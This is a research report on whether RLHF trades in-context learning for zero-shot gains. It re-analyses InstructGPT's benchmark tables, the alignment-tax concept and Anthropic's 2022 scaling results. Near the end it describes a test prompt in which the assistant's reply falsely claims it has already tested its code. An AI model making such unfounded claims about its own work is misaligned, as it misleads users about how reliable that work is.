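# Does RLHF improve zero-shot performance at the cost of in-context learning?

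## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train one in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the network's weights (its internal numbers) until it predicts the next token well on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model. In post-training, they train the base model to follow instructions and answer questions, then release the result as an "instruct" or "chat" model. This report uses "tuned model" for both.

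A 2022 essay on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models popularized the claim that post-training makes a model better when the prompt contains only an instruction, but worse when the model has to learn the task from examples in the prompt. Evidence for one half of this claim doesn't settle the other, and people often assert only one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) asserts only the gain, saying that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known method of post-training, particularly enhances performance without examples. Writers who speak of an "alignment tax" usually mean a loss of performance.

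### Prompts with and without examples

A base model only continues text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with "George W. Bush", then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, gives the name and the dates in office in two sentences and stops. Both outputs contain the right answer, but only the second would be easy for a grading program to parse.

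Users of base models therefore learned to write prompts whose natural continuation is the answer. Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. A zero-shot prompt states the task and gives no solved examples:

```
Decide whether the film review is positive or negative.

Review: The plot drags and the jokes fall flat.
Sentiment:
```

A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the review in question:

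```
Decide whether the film review is positive or negative.

Review: I would happily watch it again tomorrow.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours of my life that I will not get back.
Sentiment: negative

Review: The plot drags and the jokes fall flat.
Sentiment:
```

The weights stay the same in both cases. The model can use the two solved reviews only while processing this prompt, and nothing carries over to the next one. Improvement of this kind is called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its base model GPT-3, set the vocabulary: zero-shot for an instruction alone, one-shot for a single demonstration, and few-shot for as many demonstrations as fit in the model's input window, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a text, GPT-3 scored 81.5 zero-shot, 84.0 one-shot and 85.0 few-shot. Across 42 benchmarks,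 few-shot scores also rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did.

Calling this "learning" claims more than such results can show. The two solved reviews above show the form of the answer, one of two words, and which word goes with which kind of review. A model that has processed a great many reviews in pretraining hardly needs to be shown the second. The GPT-3 team deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its examples or recognises one from its training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, keeps this broad definition but notes that practitioners often reserve the term "in-context learning" for cases in which the model seems to learn something new. The ambiguity matters a good deal for the trade-off claim, because tuning could make examples unnecessary as a hint about form without affecting the model's capacity to learn a rule from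 them. If somebody swapped the labels, so that every enthusiastic review in the prompt was labelled "negative", prior knowledge would suggest the wrong answer and the model could get the right one only from the examples.

### Instruction tuning and RLHF

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. Lambert explains that the loss function is the same as in pretraining, but developers exclude the prompt tokens from it so that the model learns to write replies rather than users' questions. They also format each conversation with a chat template, a fixed pattern of special markers that separates the user's message from the reply. In one of Lambert's exercises, a base model of about one billion parameters rambles and repeats the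 prompt at the start of training, but after only a few hundred steps it answers concisely and stops.

RLHF normally follows. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. Hired labellers saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them. Four responses yield 6 pairwise comparisons and nine yield 36. On these comparisons OpenAI trained a separate network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The training rests on the assumption that a person's choice between responses A and B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

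P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

Once the reward model is in place, reinforcement learning can start. The model being trained (the "policy") writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The reward model only approximates what people like, and a policy that optimises it without restraint ends up producing high-scoring but poor text, with repeated phrases, sudden changes of language or nonsense. Developers guard against this with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and compare the probabilities that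 the policy and the copy assign to each of the policy's responses. The further the policy's probability exceeds the copy's, the more they subtract from the reward, so a new behaviour persists only if it adds more reward than the penalty removes.

In InstructGPT the frozen copy was the instruction-tuned model, not the base model. The penalty therefore limits how far RLHF moves the model from that starting point, but gives no direct incentive to restore an ability that instruction tuning has already weakened.

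Post-training can use prompts that contain examples as well as bare instructions. Some of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected were few-shot prompts, for which labellers wrote an instruction and several query-response pairs. Whether a given tuned model was trained on such prompts depends on its developer's data, not on the method.

People often use "RLHF" to mean all of post-training. But a difference between a base model and the chat model its developer released may come from instruction tuning, RLHF, or later stages such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. To attribute a loss of in-context learning ability to RLHF, a researcher needs a copy of the model from just before RLHF began.

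### The term "alignment tax"

The idea of a tax on alignment is older than the tuning of chatbots, and it first concerned development time rather than benchmarks. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagined two projects building a very advanced AI with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One takes care that the system does what its makers intend, and the other takes every shortcut. He proposed that the careful project would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. He drew analogies from engineering, writing that most of the cost of a rocket goes into having it not explode. The text does not use the word "tax".

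The earliest use of *alignment tax* recorded in Wiktionary is from a talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano at the EA Global conference in San Francisco on 29 August 2019, though the phrase may be older. Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

In this broad sense, the tax covers every disadvantage of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the forum where much of this discussion took place, includes developer time, extra computation and lost performance, and describes two extremes. Nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system if there is no tax, while at the maximum tax alignment destroys all of the system's performance and is impossible in practice. For a tax between these extremes, Christiano thought one could either persuade companies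 and governments to accept it or do research to lower it.

By the end of 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic were measuring what they called an "alignment tax". In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed a 4,600-word prompt, made up of 14 fictional conversations with a helpful assistant, before their models' input and tested whether the models could still solve programming and language tasks. Large models did about as well with the prompt as without it, and small models typically did worse. This loss came from the prompt and involved no change to the weights, so it differs from damage done by training, although both are called an alignment tax. A few months later, OpenAI used the term for drops in scores on public datasets during RLHF.

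In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of the leads of the InstructGPT project, separated a performance tax from a development tax (staff, computation, payment for human feedback) and a time-to-deployment tax. His rough guess was that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, and the first run through the whole process took about nine months. He defined a performance tax as existing when the pretrained model reaches performance Z on some capability and the more aligned model reaches only Z′ < Z. He preferred to express this tax in computation. If the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the pretrained model's score, the tax is 100%. Scores can also rise after alignment training, which Leike called a negative tax and which is also known as an "alignment bonus".

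Only the performance tax bears on the trade-off claim, and by 2026 papers were defining it with a formula. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the pretrained model's score on a general evaluation suite minus the same model's score after safety training. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the same kind of difference between a reference model and the aligned model, averaged over several benchmarks. A difference from the pretrained model includes the effect of every later training stage, so the choice of starting model determines what the number measures. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) makes a much narrower comparison, between two reinforcement-learning runs with equal computation, one of which had 5% of its training data replaced with alignment-focused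 data. That run scored higher on every capability test, for example 0.762 against 0.715 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This is good evidence that the alignment-focused data did not harm the abilities tested. The comparison cannot show the effects of training that both runs share, including any abilities that both may have lost since pretraining.

An average across tasks can hide large differences between them. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on preference pairs from work with financial filings. The method was a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. Scores fell by 0.55 points on information extraction, which was not a meaningful change by Yuan's test, by 3.52 points on output in JSON, a structured data format, and by 30 points on a routing task.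 The mean loss is about 11 points, which is not close to the loss on any of the three tasks.

None of these definitions specifies how many examples the prompt contains. The same model could show a performance tax when the prompt includes examples and a bonus when it does not. This is the trade-off that the claim describes, and testers cannot detect it from a single score per model.

### Four scores for each task

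A proper test takes four scores on the same task. Let B₀ be the base model's zero-shot score and Bₖ its score with k examples in the prompt. Let T₀ and Tₖ be the corresponding scores of the tuned model. Three quantities follow:

- The zero-shot change is T₀ − B₀ and the few-shot change is Tₖ − Bₖ. They show what tuning did to each kind of score.
- The example gain is a model's few-shot score minus its zero-shot score: Bₖ − B₀ for the base model and Tₖ − T₀ for the tuned model. It shows how much the examples help.
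- A strict trade-off exists when T₀ > B₀ and Tₖ < Bₖ, so that tuning raised the zero-shot score and lowered the few-shot score on the same task.

A little algebra connects them. The change in the example gain equals the few-shot change minus the zero-shot change:

(Tₖ − T₀) − (Bₖ − B₀) = (Tₖ − Bₖ) − (T₀ − B₀)

So the example gain shrinks whenever tuning helps the few-shot score less than the zero-shot score. A strict trade-off always has this effect, but the gain can also shrink without a fall in the few-shot score. Invented numbers show the difference. In each row, the base model scores 50 without examples and 70 with them.

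| Invented case | T₀ | Tₖ | Zero-shot change | Few-shot change | Example gain, base | Example gain, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict trade-off | 62 | 65 | +12 | −5 | 20 | 3 |
| Both scores fall | 45 | 65 | −5 | −5 | 20 | 20 |
| Both scores rise, zero-shot by more | 72 | 75 | +22 | +5 | 20 | 3 |

Few-shot scores alone cannot distinguish the strict trade-off from the case in which zero-shot and few-shot scores both fall, since the tuned model's few-shot score is 65 in both cases. When both scores fall by the same amount, the model has become somewhat worse at the task but benefits from examples as much as before. This is a loss of performance rather than a trade-off, because nothing improved in exchange.

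The opposite mistake, looking only at the example gain, is easier to make. The gain drops from 20 to 3 both in the strict trade-off and when both scores rise. When both scores rise, examples add little, but nobody is worse off, since a user who supplies them gets 75 instead of the base model's 70. Under the strict trade-off in the table, a user with good examples would do better with the base model, whose best score is 70 against the tuned model's 65. When both scores rise, there is no reason to use the base model on this task.

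A small gain from examples is also weak evidence that a model has lost the capacity to learn from them, because the model may already score near the maximum without them. A tuned model that gets 95% of the answers right from the instruction alone can gain at most five points, however well it uses examples.

A change in score is meaningful only if it is larger than measurement error. Lambert reports that in the project behind the open model Olmo 3, most post-training evaluations of reasoning models vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points even when the set-up stays the same. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The difference between two example gains, which combines four scores, has a standard deviation of 3 points. A drop of a point or two in a few-shot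 score on one benchmark is therefore not evidence of a trade-off.

### What can distort the scores

Random error averages out over many tasks, but four other problems bias the scores, and some of them can make a strict trade-off appear where none exists.

Differences in prompt format can distort a comparison of zero-shot and few-shot scores. Base models take plain text, while tuned models are trained to use a chat template. A tester can put few-shot examples into that template either in a single user message or as a made-up earlier conversation in which the model appears to have answered each one. Lambert warns that formatting alone can take a score from 60% to nearly zero. A tester might use the chat template for the zero-shot prompt but plain text for the few-shot prompt, because the few-shot test was written for base models. The tuned model's few-shot score might then fall just because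 the format is unfamiliar.

Testers also differ in how they score answers. They can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the permitted answers, which in the film-review task are "positive" and "negative" after the word "Sentiment:", and take the more probable one, so that no answer is invalid. They can also let the model write and compare its text with the correct answer. According to Lambert, scoring by likelihood is more common for base models and scoring of generated text is standard for tuned ones, so taking base scores from one publication and tuned scores from another is likely to mix the methods. The choice of method also affects the example gain. A base model that has to write its answer without examples may ramble, as Llama did about the year 2006, and score badly on a task that it could do. Examples show it the expected form, and its score jumps. Part of that jump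 comes from learning where to stop, which instruction tuning teaches without examples in the prompt.

Verbose replies do the most obvious harm to tuned models' scores. A chat model may respond to the film review with a sentence or two of explanation, whereas the base model continues the pattern of the examples, writing "negative" and then inventing the next review. If the parser (the software that extracts the answer) accepts only a single word in the right place, it will mark the base model right and the tuned model wrong. Testers commonly count such failures as errors, which they are for anyone who needs output in a fixed format, but they are weak evidence of whether the model understood the examples. A model can also lose skill and produce badly formatted output at the same time. The 30-point fall on Yuan's routing task built up mainly during one stretch of training, which also included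 a temporary spike in badly formatted output. Yuan's scoring allowed for such artefacts, but a test that didn't could easily mistake a temporary formatting fault for lost skill.

The last problem is that tuning data may contain test questions. Lambert recounts that the developers of Tülu 3 searched popular open datasets for overlaps with benchmark questions. They found that a widely used preference dataset included material from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and that a mathematics dataset included material from the benchmark MATH. Such contamination raises the tuned model's zero-shot score and leaves little room for examples in the prompt to improve it. A milder version of the problem can occur without leaked test questions, because many benchmarks come with a training set of similar problems, which developers may legitimately tune on. The tuned model has then seen thousands of examples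 in training even though the prompt contains none, so its zero-shot score measures something different from the base model's.

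## InstructGPT: both kinds of score before and after RLHF

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reports zero-shot and few-shot scores from before and after RLHF, which are the four scores needed to test the trade-off. Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and three tuned versions of it, at three model sizes, on eight language tasks with and without examples in the prompt. They did not calculate the gain from adding examples or check whether zero-shot and few-shot scores moved in opposite directions, but both can be worked out from the published scores.

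### Four versions of each model

The team started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (1.3B, 6B and 175B) and tuned each size in three ways:

- The SFT model learned from demonstrations by labellers, in 16 passes through the data.
- The PPO model went through RLHF. The name is short for proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that updated its weights.
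- The PPO-ptx model went through the same reinforcement learning while also continuing to train on GPT-3's pretraining text. This is the version that the paper normally means by "InstructGPT".

The tuning data included few-shot prompts. When a labeller had written K query-response pairs for an instruction, the team built K training prompts, each of which posed the query from one pair and used the other K − 1 pairs as examples. Labellers wrote 11,295 of the roughly 12,700 training prompts for the SFT model, though the paper doesn't give the share that contained examples. The reinforcement-learning stage used a separate set of 31,144 prompts, all from customers of OpenAI's API. Some customers included examples in their prompts, but this stage used none of the few-shot prompts that labellers had written.

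The difference between the SFT and PPO models only roughly measures the effect of reinforcement learning, because the PPO models started from separate supervised models, not the SFT models whose scores the paper reports. The team trained these starting models for 2 passes instead of 16, on a mixture that included 10% pretraining text. Even the plain PPO models had therefore seen some pretraining text again before reinforcement learning began.

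During reinforcement learning, the team maximised this quantity:

```
E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ]  +  γ · E[ log π_RL(z) ]
```

E stands for an average. The first part averages over customer prompts x and the model's responses y, and the second over passages z from the pretraining text.

The term r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the response, on a scale where the labellers' demonstrations average zero. The team used one 6B reward model for policies of every size.

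The next term is the KL penalty, where π_RL is the model in training and π_SFT is the frozen supervised model. The penalty's strength, β, was 0.02 by default. If a response is 100 times as probable under the model in training as under the frozen model, the penalty lowers its reward by 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09 points.

The last term is the log probability that the model assigns to ordinary pretraining text, which is what GPT-3's original training maximised. The term's weight, γ, was 27.8 for the PPO-ptx models and zero for the PPO models, so comparing the two shows what the pretraining text contributed.

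### The eight tasks

Three of the tasks are multiple choice. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, RTE asks whether a passage supports a conclusion, and SST asks whether a snippet from a film review is positive or negative. The team scored these by comparing the answer options by average log probability per token, so a model could not lose points for writing too much.

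On the other five tasks, the model had to write its answer, which the team cut off at the first line break. In WSC, the model identifies which noun a pronoun refers to. In QuAC, SQuADv2 and DROP, it answers questions about a passage, and DROP's questions require some counting or comparing. In the last task, it translates French into English. The team scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the three reading tasks with F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one.

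F1 gives a correct answer a lower score if it contains extra words. One DROP question is about which age group in a city was the second largest, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". If a model replies "People aged 25 to 44 came second", three of its seven words match the three expected words, so its F1 is 2 × 3 / (7 + 3) = 0.6 instead of 1.

All the models received the same plain-text prompts, so chat templates cannot have distorted the comparison. For most tasks, the few-shot prompts contained 15 solved examples. For DROP and SQuADv2, they contained four additional passages with their questions, and for QuAC they contained two.

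The label "zero-shot" is not quite accurate for QuAC and SQuADv2, because their prompts can contain several questions about the same passage, with all but the last answered. A model could already learn from these what an answer should look like. On these two tasks, the example gain therefore measures the benefit of adding more passages, and probably understates the full benefit of examples. DROP's zero-shot prompt contains only a passage and one question.

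The paper also reports results on two summarisation datasets, one of news articles and one of Reddit posts. The two rows match in all twelve numbers to three decimal places, which is almost certainly a copying error. Neither row could be used in a four-score test anyway, because each has only one score per model.

### RLHF without pretraining text, at 175B

B₀ and Bₖ are the largest GPT-3 model's scores without and with examples, and T₀ and Tₖ are the same scores for the PPO model made from it. Accuracies are in per cent, and the changes and gains are differences between scores.

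| Task | B₀ | Bₖ | T₀ | Tₖ | Zero-shot change | Few-shot change | Example gain, GPT-3 | Example gain, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 79.1 | 74.3 | 75.9 | −3.8 | −3.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| RTE | 56.3 | 61.4 | 70.4 | 71.1 | +14.1 | +9.7 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| SST | 89.8 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 94.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| WSC | 74.0 | 79.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | −5.7 | −14.4 | 5.8 | −2.9 |
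| QuAC | 42.55 | 45.38 | 34.52 | 36.00 | −8.03 | −9.38 | 2.83 | 1.48 |
| SQuADv2 | 64.30 | 69.75 | 43.68 | 51.95 | −20.62 | −17.80 | 5.45 | 8.27 |
| DROP | 27.53 | 35.27 | 13.08 | 27.78 | −14.45 | −7.49 | 7.74 | 14.70 |
| French to English | 38.92 | 39.93 | 24.16 | 26.58 | −14.76 | −13.35 | 1.01 | 2.42 |

None of the eight tasks shows the strict trade-off. Both scores fall on six tasks, in some cases heavily, and both rise on RTE. SST comes closest, since its zero-shot score rises slightly, but its few-shot score stays at 94.4.

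RLHF lowered performance considerably here, but in six of eight cases there was no zero-shot improvement to offset the loss. The model also didn't generally become worse at using examples. The gain from examples shrank on four tasks and grew on the other four. On DROP it nearly doubled, because the zero-shot score fell about twice as far as the few-shot score.

WSC is the only task on which the PPO model did worse with examples than without them. The test has just 104 questions, so the difference of 2.9 points is only three questions, too few to be meaningful. The fall of 14.4 points in the few-shot score is 15 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

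The loss is larger on tasks with written answers, where the smallest fall is 5.7 points, than on multiple-choice tasks, where the largest is 3.8. This could be because the PPO model learned to give fuller answers, which people often like but F1 penalises. But the few-shot prompts show the short form that the scoring requires, and the PPO model still lost 17.8 points on SQuADv2 with four solved passages in its prompt. It also lost 13 points on translation with 15 examples, although translation leaves less room for wordiness. Either the model kept to its own style despite the examples or it had lost some skill, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which. OpenAI released the models' outputs on the written tasks, so someone could check by reading them.

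### The smaller models

Ouyang and colleagues, however, summarise their results by saying that PPO without pretraining text causes regressions on many datasets, "particularly in the few-shot setting". Readers who know the trade-off claim may well take this as support for it.

The remark does not fit the 175B results very well. Scores fall on the same six tasks in both settings, and on four of those six the zero-shot score falls further. The average change over all eight tasks is −6.4 points zero-shot and −7.0 few-shot, though this average is only a rough guide because it mixes accuracy, F1 and BLEU. The remark fits the 6B results much better, since few-shot scores fall on all eight tasks and zero-shot scores on five. At 1.3B, scores fall on six tasks in each setting, though not the same six. Across all three sizes, few-shot scores fall in 20 of 24 comparisons and zero-shot scores in 17, and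 the whole difference comes from the 6B model.

The smaller PPO models also supply the only strict trade-offs, four in all:

| Task and size | Zero-shot, GPT-3 → PPO | Few-shot, GPT-3 → PPO | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1.3B | 59.2 → 81.7 | 84.2 → 79.4 | 872 |
| SST, 6B | 61.6 → 82.0 | 93.0 → 88.0 | 872 |
| RTE, 6B | 61.7 → 70.8 | 68.2 → 58.5 | 277 |
| WSC, 6B | 63.5 → 65.4 | 65.4 → 59.6 | 104 |

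The WSC result comes from two more correct answers without examples and six fewer with them, which is well within chance. RTE is better evidence of a trade-off. Out of 277 questions, the PPO model got 25 more right without examples and 27 fewer with them, and each change is a little more than twice its standard error if the scores are treated as independent samples. But the pattern does not recur at other sizes. At 1.3B the RTE score fell without examples and rose with them, and at 175B both scores rose. Among 24 pairs of scores, one or two results like this are not surprising.

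The SST result is more reliable. It appears at two model sizes on a larger test set, and the few-shot drops of about five points are roughly 2.6 and 3.6 times their standard errors. SST has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and the smaller GPT-3 models did little better than that from the instruction alone. With 15 examples, the 6B model scored 93%, so it could evidently judge sentiment and needed the examples mainly to identify the task. RLHF raised its zero-shot score to 82% mainly by helping it recognise the task from the instruction, but lowered its score with examples by five points. Someone with 15 labelled reviews would have been better off with GPT-3 at either size. At 175B, GPT-3 already scored 89.8% from the instruction alone, so RLHF had little room to improve it, and there was no few-shot loss.

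On other tasks, larger models did not avoid the loss. The zero-shot loss on SQuADv2 grew from 6.6 points at 1.3B to 11.2 at 6B and 20.6 at 175B. On SQuADv2, QuAC and translation, the 175B PPO model scored below the 6B PPO model both with and without examples, although the 175B GPT-3 model beat the 6B one on all of these tests. In Anthropic's experiments of the same year, by contrast, RLHF without any pretraining text improved the 13B and 52B models on nearly all zero-shot and few-shot tests, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

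### Supervised tuning compared with reinforcement learning

The SFT models help to locate the damage. At 175B, most of the few-shot loss on the written tasks is absent after supervised tuning and present after reinforcement learning:

| Few-shot score, 175B | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 |
| QuAC | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 |
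| French to English | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 |

Supervised tuning raised the few-shot score on QuAC and barely changed the score on DROP. It lowered translation by almost five points and SQuADv2 by almost four, but both fell far more under PPO. The PPO models started from a different supervised model, so the differences between the SFT and PPO scores don't exactly measure the effect of reinforcement learning. However, that starting model had received fewer passes of tuning and had also been trained on some pretraining text, so it should have been closer to GPT-3 than the SFT model in the table. The choice of starting model is therefore unlikely to explain the losses under PPO.

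The zero-shot score on DROP fell from 27.53 to 15.79 under supervised tuning alone, and then to 13.08 under PPO. The SFT model lost more than two fifths of its zero-shot score, but its few-shot score did not fall. This would happen if tuning had changed the form of the model's answers and four solved passages in the prompt were enough to change it back. The result is also nearly the reverse of the claimed trade-off, in which zero-shot performance improves and in-context learning gets worse.

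Supervised tuning alone produced strict trade-offs in only two of the 24 pairs of scores, and both were trivial. At 175B, the SFT model got eight more of the 872 SST reviews right without examples and seven fewer with them. At 1.3B, the few-shot score on QuAC fell by 0.07.

SST is the only task with a convincing trade-off under PPO, but SFT models of the same sizes show no trade-off on it. The 1.3B SFT model scored 87.3 zero-shot and 90.9 few-shot, and the 6B model scored 88.8 and 93.3. These zero-shot scores are higher than the PPO models', and the few-shot scores are at least as good as GPT-3's. So learning to follow the instruction does not necessarily make small models worse at SST with examples in the prompt. The labellers' few-shot prompts may have helped, especially since the paper's example of such a prompt is a sentiment task, but nobody trained an SFT model without these prompts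 to check.

### Adding pretraining text

To make the PPO-ptx models, the team calculated two updates at each step, one from the reward and one from a batch of pretraining text, and added them with the pretraining update weighted by γ. The models trained on eight passages of pretraining text for every response that the reward model scored, or about two million passages for 256,000 responses. Adding this text doubled the training time. With only four passages per response, the models often got worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. With 32, people rated the outputs higher in preliminary experiments, but training took several times as long.

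At 175B the result was as follows, with changes again measured from GPT-3:

| Task | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Zero-shot change | Few-shot change | Example gain, GPT-3 | Example gain, PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 80.7 | 82.0 | +2.6 | +2.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| RTE | 66.8 | 76.5 | +10.5 | +15.1 | 5.1 | 9.7 |
| SST | 90.0 | 93.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| WSC | 73.1 | 78.8 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
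| QuAC | 41.60 | 46.99 | −0.95 | +1.61 | 2.83 | 5.39 |
| SQuADv2 | 59.85 | 69.93 | −4.45 | +0.18 | 5.45 | 10.08 |
| DROP | 15.23 | 33.34 | −12.30 | −1.93 | 7.74 | 18.11 |
| French to English | 34.28 | 36.76 | −4.64 | −3.17 | 1.01 | 2.48 |

The few-shot scores recovered almost completely. The largest remaining loss is 3.2 points, on translation, and four scores are higher than GPT-3's, though SQuADv2's only barely. The zero-shot scores recovered less well, and DROP is still 12 points down. As a result, the model that OpenAI called InstructGPT gained more from examples than GPT-3 did on six of the eight tasks, the opposite of what the trade-off claim implies.

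SST does meet the definition of a strict trade-off here, because the model classifies two more reviews correctly without examples and five fewer with them. SST also meets it at the two smaller sizes, where few-shot accuracy falls by 0.4 and 0.7 points, compared with about five under plain PPO. The only other case is RTE at 1.3B, where the model answers 11 fewer of the 277 questions correctly in the few-shot setting, a drop of about one standard error.

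OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the public announcement of the models, claimed that OpenAI did not have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities, as measured by academic language tests. This is close to true for the few-shot scores at 175B, but hard to reconcile with the zero-shot score on DROP, which fell by almost half. Ouyang and colleagues are more careful, saying that the model still lags behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation.

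### Why a stronger KL penalty was not enough

Raising β, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, seems a simpler way to stop it from losing abilities than adding pretraining text. The team tested both methods on the 1.3B model, using DROP and SQuADv2.

With pretraining text, a γ of 20 or more reversed the losses. The reward fell somewhat as γ rose, but human ratings did not seem to depend on the exact value of γ, and 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes. In the KL experiments, the team set γ to zero and raised β as high as 2.0, 100 times the default. At that setting, the penalty for a response that has become 100 times as probable is about 9.2 points of reward, compared with 0.09 at the default. The two scores never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply.

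These experiments also used the original GPT-3 as the frozen model instead of the supervised one, so the penalty should have pulled the trained model back towards GPT-3's behaviour, but it did not repair the damage. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data itself is critical. A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to responses to customer prompts, most of which asked for writing or ideas. It does not directly restrain changes in the model's predictions on other text, such as a list of questions and answers about a passage or a French sentence next to its translation. Pretraining text is varied and includes a good deal of such material.

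Mixing in pretraining text slowed the decline on DROP and SQuADv2 but did not stop it. When the team trained the 1.3B PPO-ptx model for twice as long, with three random seeds, its scores on both tasks began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. The team also used these two tasks to judge values of γ, so the recovery on them slightly overstates how well the method works elsewhere.

The later *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar pretraining term, but reports that, with the reward model used, the KL penalty was enough to counteract the alignment tax on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, though not on code and mathematics. β was 0.04, only twice OpenAI's default, so the penalty does not always fail as it did in OpenAI's experiments. The report also says that too large a weight on pretraining text interfered with learning from the reward, while too small a weight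 did little to reduce the tax.

Few outsiders can copy the method exactly, because developers seldom release their pretraining data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) kept the extra term but calculated it on the supervised tuning data, because the original text was not available. That should help preserve what the model learned in supervised tuning, but it gives much less protection to abilities that only pretraining text exercises, which were the ones at stake in InstructGPT. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested a remedy that needs no pretraining data. It averaged a 3B model's weights from before and after RLHF, and this beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks.

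### What labellers preferred

On the eight tasks, RLHF brought few clear improvements at 175B. The evidence for it comes from labellers' judgements of the outputs. On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3), and they preferred even the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3 model. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

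A fairer comparison is with GPT-3 given a good prompt, which the paper calls few-shot GPT-3. InstructGPT won 71% (±4) of these comparisons. The reward model's formula for preferences converts the 85% win rate against GPT-3 without this prompt to a lead of about 1.7 points, and the 71% to about 0.9, so the better prompt closed roughly half of the gap.

In this comparison, the "few-shot" examples were a prefix added to every request to get GPT-3 to follow instructions, rather than solved examples of the customer's task, as in the benchmark tests. Two of the researchers each spent an hour competing to find the best prefix, and the reward model's scores decided the winner. The 71% result shows that RLHF did more for a user with a bare instruction than a general-purpose prompt did. It doesn't show how well GPT-3 would have done if each customer had supplied 15 solved examples of their task.

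The test also favoured InstructGPT to some extent, because customers had written the prompts for an earlier model of the same kind. But the results did not change significantly when the team used prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

Labellers rated the PPO and PPO-ptx models about equally, even though the 175B versions differed on SQuADv2 by 16 points without examples and 18 points with them. The mix of requests largely explains the similar ratings. Almost 46% of customers' prompts asked the model to generate text and 11% asked for brainstorming, while questions about a supplied text made up 2.6% and classification 3.5%. These customers seldom used the abilities that RLHF damaged, so a developer who relied on human preferences alone would not have noticed the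 loss.

OpenAI said in a footnote to its announcement that it had trained the models available to customers in 2022 on the same human feedback as the models in the paper, but with a slightly different method that it had not yet published. The deployed models may therefore not have had the same four scores.

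## Anthropic's 2022 assistants: how the effect changes with model size

RLHF lowered the scores of OpenAI's largest model on most tasks unless the model was also still trained on pretraining text. Anthropic's researchers left that text out of their reinforcement learning and reported in 2022 that RLHF helped their larger models and harmed their smaller ones. Their seven models shared a design and had 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, so the results show how the effect of tuning changes with size. The first tests on these models, in 2021, used no reinforcement learning.

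### A long prompt and training that replaces it

Askell and colleagues put their long prompt of conversations with an assistant before each test question, and worded the question as a request to that assistant. In the programming tests, a user asked for help with a Python function and gave its first line and a description of what it should do. The assistant's reply began with a claim that it had tested the code, and the model had to continue the reply by writing the function.

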